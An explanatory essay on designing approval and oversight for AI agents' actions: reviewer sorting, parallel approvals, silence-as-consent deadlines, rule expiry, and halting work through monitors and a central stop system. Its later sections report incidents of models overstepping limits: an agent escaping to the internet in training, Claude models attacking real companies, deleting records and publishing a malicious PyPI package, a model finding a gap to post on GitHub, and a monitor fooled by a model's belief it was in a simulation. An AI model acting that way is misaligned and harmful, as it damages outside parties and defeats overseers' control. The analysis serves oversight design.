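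How well the company sorts actions matters more than how carefully its approvers read them. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions are harmful. If the company fills the top two rows at random, its three approvers will stop about one of the 20. If it sorts well enough to send 18 of them for review, six to all three approvers and twelve to one, the approvers will stop 15 or 16 with the same amount of reading.

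The company can learn what its sorting misses by having someone read a random sample of the other 1,860 actions. This works slowly when misses are rare. If two harmful actions a day end up in the bottom row, someone who checks ten actions at random each day will come across a harmful one about every 93 working days, and may not recognize it.

The shares also depend on how many actions the agents propose. If they start proposing 4,000 a day, the same plan covers 3.5% of them instead of 7%.

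### One approver who consults the rest

A company that requires three signatures can instead make one person answerable for the decision and have that person ask the others for advice. The advisers can object, but they can't block the decision. The German authorities that Fukuyama admires work somewhat like this. Rinehart's closest American example is a Federal Aviation Administration rule that created a single, flexible license for commercial space launches.

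A sole approver can't assume, as the approvers in the blame model did, that somebody else will read the request. It is also obvious who is responsible for a delay.

Requiring one approval instead of three can reduce the total reading, but the reduction depends on how often the approver asks for advice. If three people must each read and approve 100 actions, they do 300 readings in total. If one person decides and asks both colleagues about one action in ten, the total is 120. If that person asks them about every action, the total is 300 again.

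Advice can also turn back into a veto. An approver who overrules a written warning from the security team will look reckless if the action goes wrong, so they may refuse whenever anyone objects. A company can discourage this by judging approvers on the good actions they held up as well as the bad ones they approved. But even a confident approver will miss some harmful actions that a second reader would have caught.

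Each approver has more power when there are fewer of them, just as each permit holder in the parking-lot model charges more. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it gave one government a say over which businesses could use a leading product first.

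If the only approver is hostile, an applicant has nobody else to persuade, as wind developers found in 2025 before the courts intervened. A right of appeal would help, and it would add little delay if applicants could use it only after a refusal. Someone else also has to be able to decide when the approver is on vacation.

### Approvals in parallel

When several people must approve a request, they can at least consider it at the same time. Federal agencies do something similar when they share one environmental study, as 21 cooperating agencies did for the second SunZia review.

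The wait doesn't shrink to the length of one average review, because reviews vary and the request has to wait for the slowest. Suppose review times vary as they do in the queue model and average m days. The average wait for n approvers working in parallel is then

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

If each approver takes one day on average, three approvers take 1.8 days in parallel and 3 days in sequence. Five take 2.3 days in parallel instead of 5. Another approver working in parallel still adds some delay, but much less than a full day.

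Parallel approval shortens the wait but does not reduce the reading. If three people had to approve all 2,000 actions in parallel, they would do 6,000 readings. This is slightly more than in a sequence, where approvers never see what an earlier one has refused. At the earlier error rates, where an approver passes about 94% of all proposals, a sequence takes 2.8 readings per action and a parallel review takes 3. Parallel review wastes more reading when proposals often fail. If approvers refuse half of what they see, a sequence takes 1.75 readings per action and a parallel review still takes 3.

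It also causes trouble when a reviewer asks for changes. If the lawyer approves a contract on Monday and the security reviewer has a clause rewritten on Tuesday, the lawyer has approved an outdated version. The lawyer must read the contract again, or the company must trust that the new clause raises no legal issue.

### When silence counts as consent

Some American rules for telecommunications attach a consequence to an approver's silence, and they vary a good deal in how far they go.

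In 2009 the FCC set time limits, known as shot clocks, for local governments to decide on cell tower applications. If a government missed the deadline, the wireless company could sue over the delay, as Rinehart explains, but it did not automatically get the permit. Under later federal rules, a request to make modest changes to an existing tower counts as granted if the local government hasn't decided within 60 days.

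The FCC now wants deadlines for wired networks as well. Under the plan described in Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*, the FCC would presume that a state or city had effectively prohibited the service if it failed to act within four months. Industry and local governments still disagreed sharply over the deadlines and proposed fee limits (Neenan 2026, *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting*).

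A missed deadline can also settle a preliminary question rather than the final decision. A federal rule on attaching equipment to utility poles, reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives a utility 10 business days to tell an applicant that an application is incomplete. If the utility doesn't respond, the application counts as complete, but not as approved. The utility can't delay the start of its review by saying nothing, but it isn't forced to accept unsafe equipment.

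Consent by silence favors whoever can flood the queue. Suppose a request counts as approved after five working days, and one approver reads 80 a day. An applicant who files 1,000 requests at once will get 600 through unread. If one is harmful and the approver reads them in random order, it has a 60% chance of going ahead unread. People filling in forms by hand would struggle to file that many, but AI agents could do it in minutes, and without intending to flood the queue. If silence meant refusal, the same flood would instead cause honest requests to be refused unread.

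A cap on pending requests would keep approvers from receiving more than they can read. An approver who reads 80 requests a day can clear 400 in five days, so none would pass unread if the company never let more than 400 wait. A government can also charge for review. Rinehart describes how drug companies pay fees in exchange for review deadlines, and credits the arrangement with saving lives and returning $7 billion to $11 billion. The fees help because extra applications bring in money to hire extra reviewers. BAAJA instead penalizes officials who miss its deadlines, which doesn't help an office that is short of staff.

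OpenAI uses the opposite default for its most serious alarms. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Missing the deadline therefore stops the work, whereas under the cell-tower rule it lets the applicant go ahead. Both defaults make sense where they are used. OpenAI's suits its alarms because a paused training run can be restarted, but data that a model has sent to strangers can't be retrieved.

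### Expiry dates and caps

If a required approval has an expiry date, it lapses unless somebody argues for keeping it, so nobody has to take the blame for removing it. In 2019 Idaho let all its administrative rules expire and then reauthorized the ones it considered necessary. Rinehart reports that this simplified 95% of the state's regulations, though that figure doesn't show how much faster people got permits afterward. He also calls such overhauls politically difficult.

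Expiry fails if people renew rules without examining them. Suppose a company adds ten approvals a year, each of which lapses after three years unless managers renew it. If they renew a share q of the approvals that come up, the number in force settles at about

30/(1 − q).

That is 60 approvals if managers renew half of them, 150 if they renew 80%, and 600 if they renew 95%. Without expiry dates, the number would grow forever, but a company that renews nearly every approval may not notice much difference. Expiry can also remove a useful check because the person who understood it has left.

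Under a cap on required approvals, anyone who wants to add one has to propose one to drop. President Trump issued a related order in 2017, which told federal agencies to identify two regulations to repeal for each new one. President Biden revoked it in 2021. The order covered regulations in general, so an agency could have obeyed it without removing any of the approvals needed for a power line.

A department can also meet a cap on approvals without removing any. If it is limited to two, it may merge three approvals into one form that still needs three signatures inside the department. A cap on total waiting time would be harder to evade. The best number of approvers also rises with the harm an action could do, so a single cap would give dangerous actions too few approvers or routine ones too many. A company that has already sorted its actions into classes could set a separate cap for each.

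### Review afterwards, with the power to halt

If people can't review most actions beforehand, they can watch the work and stop it when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes how the company combines a few approvals with this kind of supervision. The paper divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public.

日本時事新聞 reports that at OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so approval at that point matters a great deal. Nobody approves each action within a stage. OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and no team of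 people could have read all their requests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a further check during research, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a developer trains a leading model through trial and reward.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that lets staff halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. It acts on the machinery that produces the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because servers briefly store their permission to run instead of checking it continuously. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output stops.

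The 35 seconds start only once somebody decides to halt, and that decision can take much longer. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half more hours.

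At 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, the agents in the worked example would take two or three actions in 35 seconds, 75 in the 18 minutes before a person looked, and 625 in two and a half hours. A company that wants to limit the damage should therefore put more effort into speeding up detection and decisions than into shortening the last 35 seconds.

Halts also cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company paused the training of its most advanced models after the September escape, for the second time in less than three months. A company under more competitive pressure might set its alarms to go off less often.

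The power to halt work only helps if someone notices the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, and in each the model worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours without anyone stepping in. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. It didn't find the fourth until August, about seven months after it happened, because its first search had missed those records.

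Some of the damage was hard or impossible to undo. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

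Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. Checking each test's connection once, before the test began, would have covered every action in the run and taken far less work than approving the actions individually. The checker would have had to try the connection, though, because the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access.

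Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behavior. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the behavior when it ran the test. Another monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI case because it concluded from that reasoning that the whole exercise was a simulation.

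In a milder case, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the method and were using it in their own work.

A company can give a monitor or a person time to stop an agent's action by delaying the moment when it becomes permanent. For example, it can keep deleted records for 30 days, send large payments the next morning and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. The agent can usually get on with other work in the meantime. Delays don't work for actions that must happen quickly, such as shutting off a leaking valve, and they don't help if nobody checks the action before the time runs out.
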